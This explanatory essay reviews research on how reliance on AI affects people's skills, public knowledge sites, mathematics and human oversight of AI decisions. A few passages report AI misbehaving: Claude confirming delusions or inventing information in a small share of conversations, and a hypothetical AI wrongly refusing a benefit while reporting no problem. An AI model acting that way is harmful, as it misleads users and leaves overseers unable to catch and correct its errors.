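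Links to sources give people something to check besides the AI's own account. In the experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), these links reduced reliance on incorrect answers and increased it on correct ones. Opening and reading the sources takes time, but it is usually less work than researching the question from scratch. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Links that are broken or lead to poor sources are unlikely to help.

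## Whether using AI weakens people's own skills

People need some skill of their own to catch an AI's mistakes, and they may lose that skill, or never acquire it, if the AI does the work. Accounts of this risk often conflate performing better with the tool, learning less while using it, and losing a skill already held.

Suppose a student solves 50% of algebra problems alone in September and 90% with a chatbot. In December she solves 55% alone, while classmates who practised without AI solve 65%. The chatbot raised her score by 40 points when she had it. She learned 10 points less than her classmates, but she didn't lose skill, because she solves more problems alone than she did in September.

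To measure the first effect, researchers compare people doing the same task with and without AI. To measure the second, they compare two similar groups of learners, one practising with AI and one without, on a test that both take unaided. Deskilling, the loss of a skill after relying on a tool, is the hardest to measure. Researchers have to know how well people performed before they had the tool, and they need a similar group that never used it, since performance can fall for other reasons. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title to describe beginners who never become good in the first place.

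Companies' records of how people use AI mostly show people applying skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records are large enough but cannot show whether anyone is learning, which controlled experiments can show only on a small scale.

### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students different kinds of help with mathematics. The students attended a large school in Turkey and had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which ran on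 the same model, GPT-4, but was instructed to give hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as them.

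The hints therefore removed most or all of the harm, but they produced no lasting benefit despite the large improvement in practice scores. A teacher who saw only those scores would have concluded that both tools were working very well.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar experiment at the AI company Anthropic with 52 programmers. All of them used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

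According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With either figure, the AI group's average was about a quarter lower than the other group's. The "17%" in accounts of this experiment is the gap in percentage points, so it is not the same measure as the 17% in Bastani and colleagues' experiment.

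The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to the AI. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Four of the 26 people without AI never finished the second task, but their group still learned more.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. The seven participants who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may simply have been keener to learn.

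### A few minutes with AI, then none

Trio was new to everyone in that experiment. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested adults on skills most already had. In two experiments people worked on fractions, and in a third they answered questions about short texts. Some could use an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

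| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that check by copying answers. This removed many more weak participants from the group without AI. For the later experiments, they instead used a test that everyone took before the AI became available, and the gap on fraction problems shrank from 17 points to six.

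People can't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The group without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 similar problems, while the AI group mostly had not. The AI group also gave up more often, although the difference in the repeated fractions experiment could be due to chance. If the AI group would have solved every extra problem it skipped, skipping would account for about half the gap in each experiment. Payment did not depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to keep trying once the work felt harder.

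In the repeated experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and this subgroup solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but the AI users chose how to use the assistant, as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

Liu and colleagues also asked participants not to use other AI tools, and online participants may ignore such requests. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Such cheating could make the measured gap too large or too small.

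*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) found that people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had more trouble recalling their own arguments and had weaker connectivity between brain regions as they wrote. The sample was small, and researchers dispute what the brain recordings mean. Weaker connectivity may show only that people were doing less of the work at that moment, and it does not show that their ability to write had declined.

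### Chatbots compared with web search

Most of these experiments compared using AI with working without help. The marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun instead compared chatbots with ordinary web search in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, summarised in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). People who learned about a topic from a chatbot's summary developed shallower knowledge than those who followed search links, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun think that people learn by finding and combining sources, which a summary makes unnecessary.

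Some of this evidence comes from participants' own reports of how much they had learned, and the rest from advice they wrote for others. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 people rated this advice without knowing how the writer had researched it. They found the advice based on chatbot answers less helpful and less informative, and were less willing to follow it. Someone who learns from a chatbot may therefore give less useful advice to others. However, PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants received the same payment however good their advice was, so people with a stake in the topic might have put more effort into learning about it.

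*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested knowledge directly and found the opposite. In the experiment, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen group could also use ChatGPT or any other AI. About two-thirds of that group used AI.

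On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and those who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher. On a new unaided test a week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead of the other group's 49.5%. Both gains equal 0.27 standard deviations, which would typically lift an average student above about 61% of the comparison group. Students who had been allowed AI in the first session also wrote clearer and more relevant essays when working unaided a week later.

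Students who had been allowed AI also broke the rules of the first test more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of the immediate gain. The gain a week later is harder to explain this way.

The two sets of results are compatible if the effect depends on what AI replaces. Melumad and Yun's participants read a summary instead of searching. The Middlebury students with AI could also search, and they spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching than those without AI. Students in both groups had little to gain from finishing early and spent about 33 minutes on the task. Contractor and Reyes therefore measured how much students learned in a fixed time, and they caution that students who use AI to save time may learn less overall.

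### Tutoring that improves unaided ability

Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments. On average, AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations. Some estimates were negative, including Bastani and colleagues' result of −0.19 for GPT Base. Classroom practice with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance raised test scores by 0.21 to 0.26, and an AI tutor based on the course textbook raised exam performance by 0.34. Many of these experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence of what happens when people use an ordinary chatbot as they please.

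Two more studies point to benefits from AI help designed for learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those with no help. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's help. The economist Philip Oreopoulos led a trial of an AI tutor for mathematics practice and, according to FutureEd, sees hints of a benefit over having no AI but does not consider the matter settled.

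In the successful designs, students still do the part of the work they learn from. A tutor can ensure this by withholding solutions, but only if students can't get them from another chatbot.

### Schoolwork over months and years

Outside experiments, students choose their own tools and can use them to finish sooner. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary school students in a Chinese county for 30 months, comparing how results changed after students started using AI with the results of students who never used it. After about six months, users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly exams without AI had fallen by 20%.

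Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell more slowly, since these exams cover several years of material. The average user scored about 5% to 7% lower. Users who had started at least two years earlier scored an estimated 24% lower on the high school exam and 18% lower on the college exam. Most of the losses were among the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework implausibly fast and still got high marks. Users who spent as long on homework as other students lost little.

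Users and non-users had almost identical scores before the users started, which supports the view that AI caused the fall. But students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and they reported their own starting dates. The effect is also very large. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, or about half that when measured within single subjects, whereas Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 for 747 trials of educational programmes. The estimated loss after five months of use also shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, even though the tools improved. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers adapted. But better tools should make it easier to avoid the work, so something other than AI may account for part of the early losses.

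Records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, suggest a smaller loss. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. Response times did not change in supervised tests, where students could not easily use AI.

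The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. The odds of answering a word problem correctly had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems. If students previously got 70% of word problems right, that would mean about 64% now. The true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain without AI. But FutureEd notes that the researchers could not see what else was on students' screens. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

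The same use of AI may be associated with different results for different people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise and compete. Users whose records showed stronger signs of relying on AI improved more slowly, except among programmers selected for the major international contests. Those contests ban AI, so the programmers selected may be those who use it to learn more rather than to avoid practice.

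### Doctors who already had the skill

Most of these studies concern people who were still learning. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on the loss of an established skill. Doctors use colonoscopy to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

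In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. Researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction, between September 2021 and March 2022. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth in relative terms.

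A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall in adenoma detection, because anything else that changed at the same time could have had the same effect. The centres may have seen healthier patients in the second period, or the doctors may have been busier. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' sex and age (the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over), and the odds were still 31% lower in the second period. But researchers cannot adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Following similar centres that did not introduce AI over the same months would have helped, because if detection had fallen there too, AI would be an unlikely explanation.

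Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since a few months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have grown used to a machine that marks growths and searched less carefully when it was switched off. That would be just as harmful to patients, but a doctor could probably correct a lapse of attention much faster than relearn a skill.

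Specialists have drawn different conclusions. A comment quoted by Scimex called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a different study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the technology over time.

### How large and lasting the losses are

In one of Collins and colleagues' simulations, each use of AI reduced a person's ability to learn alone by 10%. Liu and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison because they fixed the number of problems people could take to the AI. At the simulation's rate, people would have been 69% less likely to solve a problem unaided after 11 fraction problems. In the experiment, they were 8% less likely, or 16% if they had mainly asked for answers. After five reading problems, the same rate would have produced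 a 41% fall, but the measured fall was 15%. The measured losses work out to between 0.7% and 3% per problem, and they include people who stopped trying.

If AI caused the whole fall in the Polish centres, and each doctor had used it in only 20 examinations, the loss would be about 1% per use. Among the Chinese students, monthly exam scores stopped falling after about six months, but in the simulation, ability keeps falling with every use until almost none remains.

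If a whole lesson counts as one use, the 17% drop that Bastani and colleagues found is larger than the 10% assumed in the simulation. But their students did worse on material they had just covered, whereas the simulated agents became worse at learning anything new. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that missed learning could eventually make new material harder to learn too, because later lessons build on earlier ones. A single rate per use also leaves out the people who asked for hints or explanations, who often lost no skill and sometimes gained some.

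Researchers know less about how long the losses last. Bastani and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Liu and colleagues all tested people minutes or hours after they used AI. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had done coursework with ChatGPT still performed worse later. The Middlebury students, by contrast, kept most of their gain for a week. Unlike the simulated agents, people can practise again, but none of the studies that found a loss tracked people after they went back to working without AI.

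## Evidence from public knowledge sites, usage records and mathematics

If the economic models are right, people who get answers from AI will contribute less to shared knowledge. Public websites are a good place to check this because they record how much people ask, answer and edit.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Programmers post questions on Stack Overflow, answer other people's and vote on both. The answers stay online for anyone who later has the same problem. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, tested whether people posted less because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022.

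Activity on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT's release, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. To separate ChatGPT's effect from this decline, the researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. They chose its Russian-language version and Segmentfault, a Chinese equivalent, because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. They also chose Mathematics and Math Overflow, which cover university and research mathematics, because the free version of ChatGPT then handled these subjects badly.

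Over the first six months, posting on Stack Overflow was on average 15% lower than expected from the comparison sites. The gap grew as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. The 15% average is uncertain, with a range of about 5% to 24% based on its standard error. For questions alone, the average gap was 10%, which could be due to chance. The 25% figure covers questions and answers together, although Kallel and El Louadi describe it as a fall in questions.

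Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a lower bound because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway. Any resulting fall in activity on the comparison sites would make Stack Overflow's fall look smaller.

The votes that posts received in their first five weeks hardly changed, which suggests that the loss was not limited to poor questions, where it would matter less. People with up to 100 earlier posts wrote about 21% fewer posts, while the number from first-time posters fell only slightly. Posts about widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript fell most, which is consistent with people switching to ChatGPT where it has had the most text to learn from.

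According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), a later study by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 of the site's contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were disproportionately likely to withdraw.

Since then, the number of questions has collapsed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these monthly counts from the site's public database:

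| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Questions fell by 47% in the eight and a half years before ChatGPT and by 99% in the four years after it. If they had kept falling at the earlier rate, there would have been about 82,000 in September 2026. The true fall is probably steeper, because the database excludes deleted questions and moderators have had longer to delete the old ones.

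Some programmers blame the site's own culture, in which moderators quickly closed questions as duplicates and beginners often met a harsh tone. That could explain the decline before 2022 and why people left so readily once they had an alternative. Nobody can repeat the original comparison to measure how much of the later fall AI caused, because people in Russia and China now have capable models too, and those models are good at mathematics. Still, it is hard to think of another cause large enough to explain that fall.

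### Fewer readers on Wikipedia, but perhaps not fewer editors

Wikipedia's readers take knowledge from it and its editors add to it, so AI could affect one group without affecting the other. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) studied both groups in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*. The team included Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, two of the economists who developed the knowledge-collapse model.

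An earlier study of Wikipedia as a whole had found no significant drop in activity. Lyu and colleagues suspected that activity had still fallen on the articles ChatGPT could most easily replace. They took 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020, asked GPT-3.5 to write an encyclopedia article for each title, and measured how similar its text was to the real article. They then compared the articles GPT-3.5 had matched well with those it had matched poorly, from a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after.

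Among articles up to six months old, those that GPT-3.5 matched well lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the others. They also lost about seven edits a month, but that difference could be due to chance. For articles more than ten months old, Lyu and colleagues found no reliable difference in edits.

These losses are relative, since activity on the well-matched articles stayed roughly level after ChatGPT's release while the others gained views and edits. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and nearly all the articles in the six-month comparison were newer, so the training data probably didn't include them. The well-matched articles may have covered subjects that were already well documented, while the poorly matched ones may have covered news. Greater public interest in recent events during 2023 could then have produced the same gap.

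MIT's summary of the knowledge-collapse model cites declining activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as suggestive evidence. Stack Overflow's record supports the model much better than Wikipedia's does. Readers who ask ChatGPT instead of opening Wikipedia are only copying from a different source, which doesn't make the encyclopedia worse. It would get worse if editors lost interest because fewer people read their work, and Lyu and colleagues warn that editors may react more slowly than readers.

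### Has the reasoning stopped or moved?

Even on Stack Overflow, fewer posts do not prove that people are learning less. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis, where researchers cannot see it. Researchers who only count public posts could not tell this shift from a decline in learning.

In a company statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's head of community similarly argues that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for its loss, since AI systems pass on what programmers wrote on the site. The company sells that material to AI developers, so it has an interest in making this argument. The argument is also stronger for old software than for new, because somebody has to solve a new problem before a model can repeat the solution.

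Some evidence suggests that people mainly gave up the exchanges a chatbot could replace. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises research in which ChatGPT's release reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. It also summarises other research in which the questions people still posted became more complex.

For shared knowledge, though, reasoning in private is not much better than not reasoning at all. Rogers' individual learners help the next generation only because others can see what they do. Cornelißen describes how someone who met an error two years after it was discussed in a public thread could find the answer there, along with objections to it and perhaps a comment that it no longer worked in version 3. A solution found in a chat usually stays in one person's history, and five colleagues may ask the same question and get slightly different answers.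 An AI company may train on those chats, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the data then belong to that company and nobody else can build on them.

The distinction matters more for people's own abilities, and settling it would require different data. Researchers could test the same programmers every year on new problems, without AI help. If the reasoning had only moved to private chats, their scores should hold up. With users' permission, researchers could also read a sample of those chats to see whether the programmer or the AI found the solution. A programmer who tests three suggestions and corrects the last one is still learning, unlike one who pastes in the first.

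To find out whether shared knowledge is deteriorating, researchers could compare how well AI models answer questions about software released before and after public discussion dwindled. If the models did equally well on both, they would be getting new knowledge from other sources, such as documentation and published code. Cornelißen considers it an open question whether those sources are enough.

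### What programmers say about checking

Surveys give some idea of how many developers use AI. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83% of respondents looked for answers by searching online and 70% by asking an AI.

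Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) also asked about 14,300 people how far they trusted AI's output at work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

The company adds these up to report that 87% trust AI to some degree, compared with 31% a year earlier. But more than half of that 87% trust it only when they can easily check it, which is close to what critical social learners do. Few programmers say they would let AI make an important decision.

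What they do in practice is less clear. In the same survey, 93% said it was at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources. Only 16% said they visited Stack Overflow more often to check where an AI answer came from, fewer than the year before. The rest may check in other ways, such as running the code, or may not check at all.

The survey relies on self-reports, which can be inaccurate. People in Yu and colleagues' experiments misjudged how long short tasks would take with AI, and programmers may also misjudge how often they check. People who no longer visit Stack Overflow are also less likely to answer its survey. Programmers are a special case, because they can test much of what an AI gives them within seconds.

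### Conversations in which people cede judgment

Records of conversations don't depend on people's memory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs about reality, and for conversations in which people let Claude make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. In one pattern, people asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent its words almost unchanged, and came back for the next message.

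Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude for example confirmed a delusion or invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for around 40% of all conversations.

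People gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to other conversations. In Rogers' model, copiers return to learning when copying starts to give poor results. But these ratings suggest that, at least in the short run, people may be satisfied with an adviser even when they are deferring to it most.

Moderate and severe cases also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The data came from conversations that people chose to rate, so the increase could reflect a change in who gives ratings. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

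The estimates for the rarest categories are also the least certain. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a moderate case as severe still counted as agreement. If Claude wrongly put just one conversation in 2,000 into the most common severe category, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the reported 0.076%.

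The low rates do not show that people usually judge for themselves. The study looked for distorted beliefs and surrendered values, and its first step removed purely technical conversations. Someone who copies a tax calculation or 50 lines of code without reading them would not appear in its figures. Sharma and colleagues also deliberately leave out most deskilling because, they argue, losing the ability to navigate by the stars does not disempower a person who has GPS.

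Chat logs record what a person asked and what the AI replied. They rarely show whether the person checked the answer with a doctor or acted on it at once, and never whether they could have worked it out alone. Sharma and colleagues found that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contained clear signs that the user had acted on a false belief or taken a step they regretted, but people seldom return to a chatbot to report how things turned out.

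Rates per conversation also don't measure how many people are affected. Someone who has three conversations a day has more than 1,000 a year, so a rate of one in 1,300 averages out at nearly one severe case per person per year. But the number of people affected could be far smaller if a few users account for most of the cases. To find out, researchers would have to follow individuals over time, which is harder without invading their privacy.

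### Mathematics, where AI finds new answers

In most of the models, AI passes on what people already know. Mathematics is the best counterexample, because in the autumn of 2026 AI systems solved famous problems that had no known answer to copy.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. In November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, after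 about six weeks. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that only a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had expected people and AI to prove it around 2050.

In Rogers' terms, these systems are individual learners whose discoveries everyone can copy. The basic knowledge-collapse model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. These systems show that this assumption is false in at least one field, and they fit the extension of the model in which AI does add to general knowledge.

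They built on definitions, methods and theorems that people had developed over centuries. It is also disputed how much of the Navier–Stokes proof was the AI's own idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, which OpenAI denies. Even on Buckmaster's account, though, the finished proof was new.

Mathematical answers also don't become outdated, because a proved theorem stays true. An AI that is excellent at mathematics may still give outdated advice on subjects that change, such as tax law.

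### Why a proof is easy to check

All three results came with proofs that a computer could check. Mathematicians write such proofs in a language like Lean, which requires them to spell out every step. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The check requires no insight into the problem, and it is the same whether a professor, a student or an AI wrote the proof.

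The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines, which would take a person almost 200 days to read at one line a second without sleep. DeepTech reports that members of the Lean community instead compiled the code independently and confirmed that it passed. People still have to check that the statement being proved was translated correctly, although it is usually far shorter than the proof. If the translation is wrong, even a flawless proof proves something else.

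Checking therefore takes a tiny fraction of the effort of discovery, and anyone can repeat the check. In Le's model, the AI's accuracy approaches 100% as the effort of checking approaches zero.

Most advice has no such test. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to start taking a drug to prevent heart disease. No set of axioms determines whether the drug is right for this patient. The result may take ten years to appear, and even then the patient can't see what would have happened without the drug. Other patients' results can help, but only if somebody runs a trial. A computer program falls somewhere in between, because tests can show that it works, but only in the cases somebody thought to try.

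Even a perfect check shows only that a theorem is true, not why. Understanding sometimes follows quickly. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's result. They had learned from the discovery, much as participants in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment learned to accept early losses. But by late November nobody had made sense of the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians could be certain of the result but could not yet have reconstructed the argument without the machine.

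### Young mathematicians who may leave

People will keep absorbing such proofs only if enough of them still train as mathematicians. In October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Nearly all respondents replied before 6 October, so the survey does not reflect the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

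More than three-quarters said AI's rapid progress was reducing their motivation, according to DeepTech. Over half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet more than 60% paid for a subscription themselves, and about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind colleagues in publishing. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* adds that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

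These answers don't establish that the field is dying, although Romero (2026) interprets them that way in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. The questionnaire began informally in one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. The 70% also includes people who may well stay, such as someone whose chance of staying has fallen from 90% to 80%. The number of people who apply for doctoral places and academic posts over the next few years would be much better evidence.

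If many did leave, it might be because a machine now makes the discoveries that used to earn them recognition and a job, rather than because copying is easier, as in Rogers' model. The effect on shared skill could be the same, since in Henrich's model a difficult skill survives only while enough people practise it.

The rewards for mathematicians could change, however. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect AI to discover much interesting mathematics soon, and think mathematicians should concentrate on understanding and explaining it and on repairing the existing literature. Now that an AI can produce a decent result within an hour, they propose that universities rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring, instead of treating papers as decisive. Young mathematicians would then have a reason to master proofs that AI had already found.

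## What this means for human oversight of AI

Few of the decisions that AI systems make or recommend can be checked automatically, as a formal proof can. If an AI wrongly refuses somebody a benefit and reports no problem, the refusal stands until someone with the power to reverse it notices the mistake. Human oversight is people's ability to notice and reverse such mistakes, and it depends on knowledge and skill that widespread deference can erode. Overseers most need that knowledge and skill when the AI is wrong.

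### What it takes to catch an unreported error

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), how well oversight works depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions are effective. Someone reviewing an AI's decisions therefore needs skill, time, authority, and evidence that the AI did not supply.

People who lack the skill may see that something is wrong and still be unable to correct it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Its pilots had inadequate training and little information about the software, and struggled to override it in emergencies. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

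Even a skilled benefits officer who reads only an AI's summary of an application can't tell that the AI left out a payslip. The officer has to open the file or call the applicant to find out, and has no time for either if the office expects a decision every minute.

In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in the UK. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no authority to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

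An employer can give reviewers more time or authority within a day, but skill can take years to build, and independent evidence exists only if somebody still collects it.

### Why the incentive weakens as AI improves

Suppose that a reviewer sees 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct decisions.

| AI's error rate | Errors made by the AI | Errors caught | Correct decisions overridden | Share of overrides that are right | Errors left after review |
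|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 180 | 77% | 580 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 23% | 238 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 200 | 3% | 204 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Overrides become less reliable because there are fewer errors to find, while the number of correct decisions that look wrong hardly changes. At these rates, review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 3.2% of the time.

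A reviewer could still be worth having if the errors they catch are much worse than the ones they introduce. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a caught error would have to be 3.3 times as harmful as a mistaken override. At 0.1%, it would have to be 33 times as harmful. An organisation can also treat an override as a request for a second, slower examination instead of a final decision. At 0.1%, that would mean re-examining 206 cases to correct six.

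The employer also has less reason to pay for review as the AI becomes more accurate. If each decision takes three minutes to check, checking 10,000 takes 500 hours. That is about eight hours for each error caught when the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and 83 hours when it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

The EDPS notes that reviewers may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to be right. With the most accurate AI in the table, the system would be right in 97 of every 100 overrides. A reviewer who simply approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time and would have no obvious need to keep studying the subject. Deferring to the AI and no longer studying the subject therefore make sense for the individual reviewer, as copying does for the individual in Rogers' model.

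### Errors that an average conceals

Average accuracy gives every error the same weight. An AI that makes ten mistakes in 10,000 benefit decisions is 99.9% accurate whether each mistake delays a small payment by a day or leaves a family without money for food.

It also doesn't show whom the errors affect. Suppose 20 of the applicants have records under two surnames, and all ten mistakes concern them. The AI is then right only half the time for these applicants. A reviewer who sees one such case a month may not notice the pattern, especially if colleagues handle the others.

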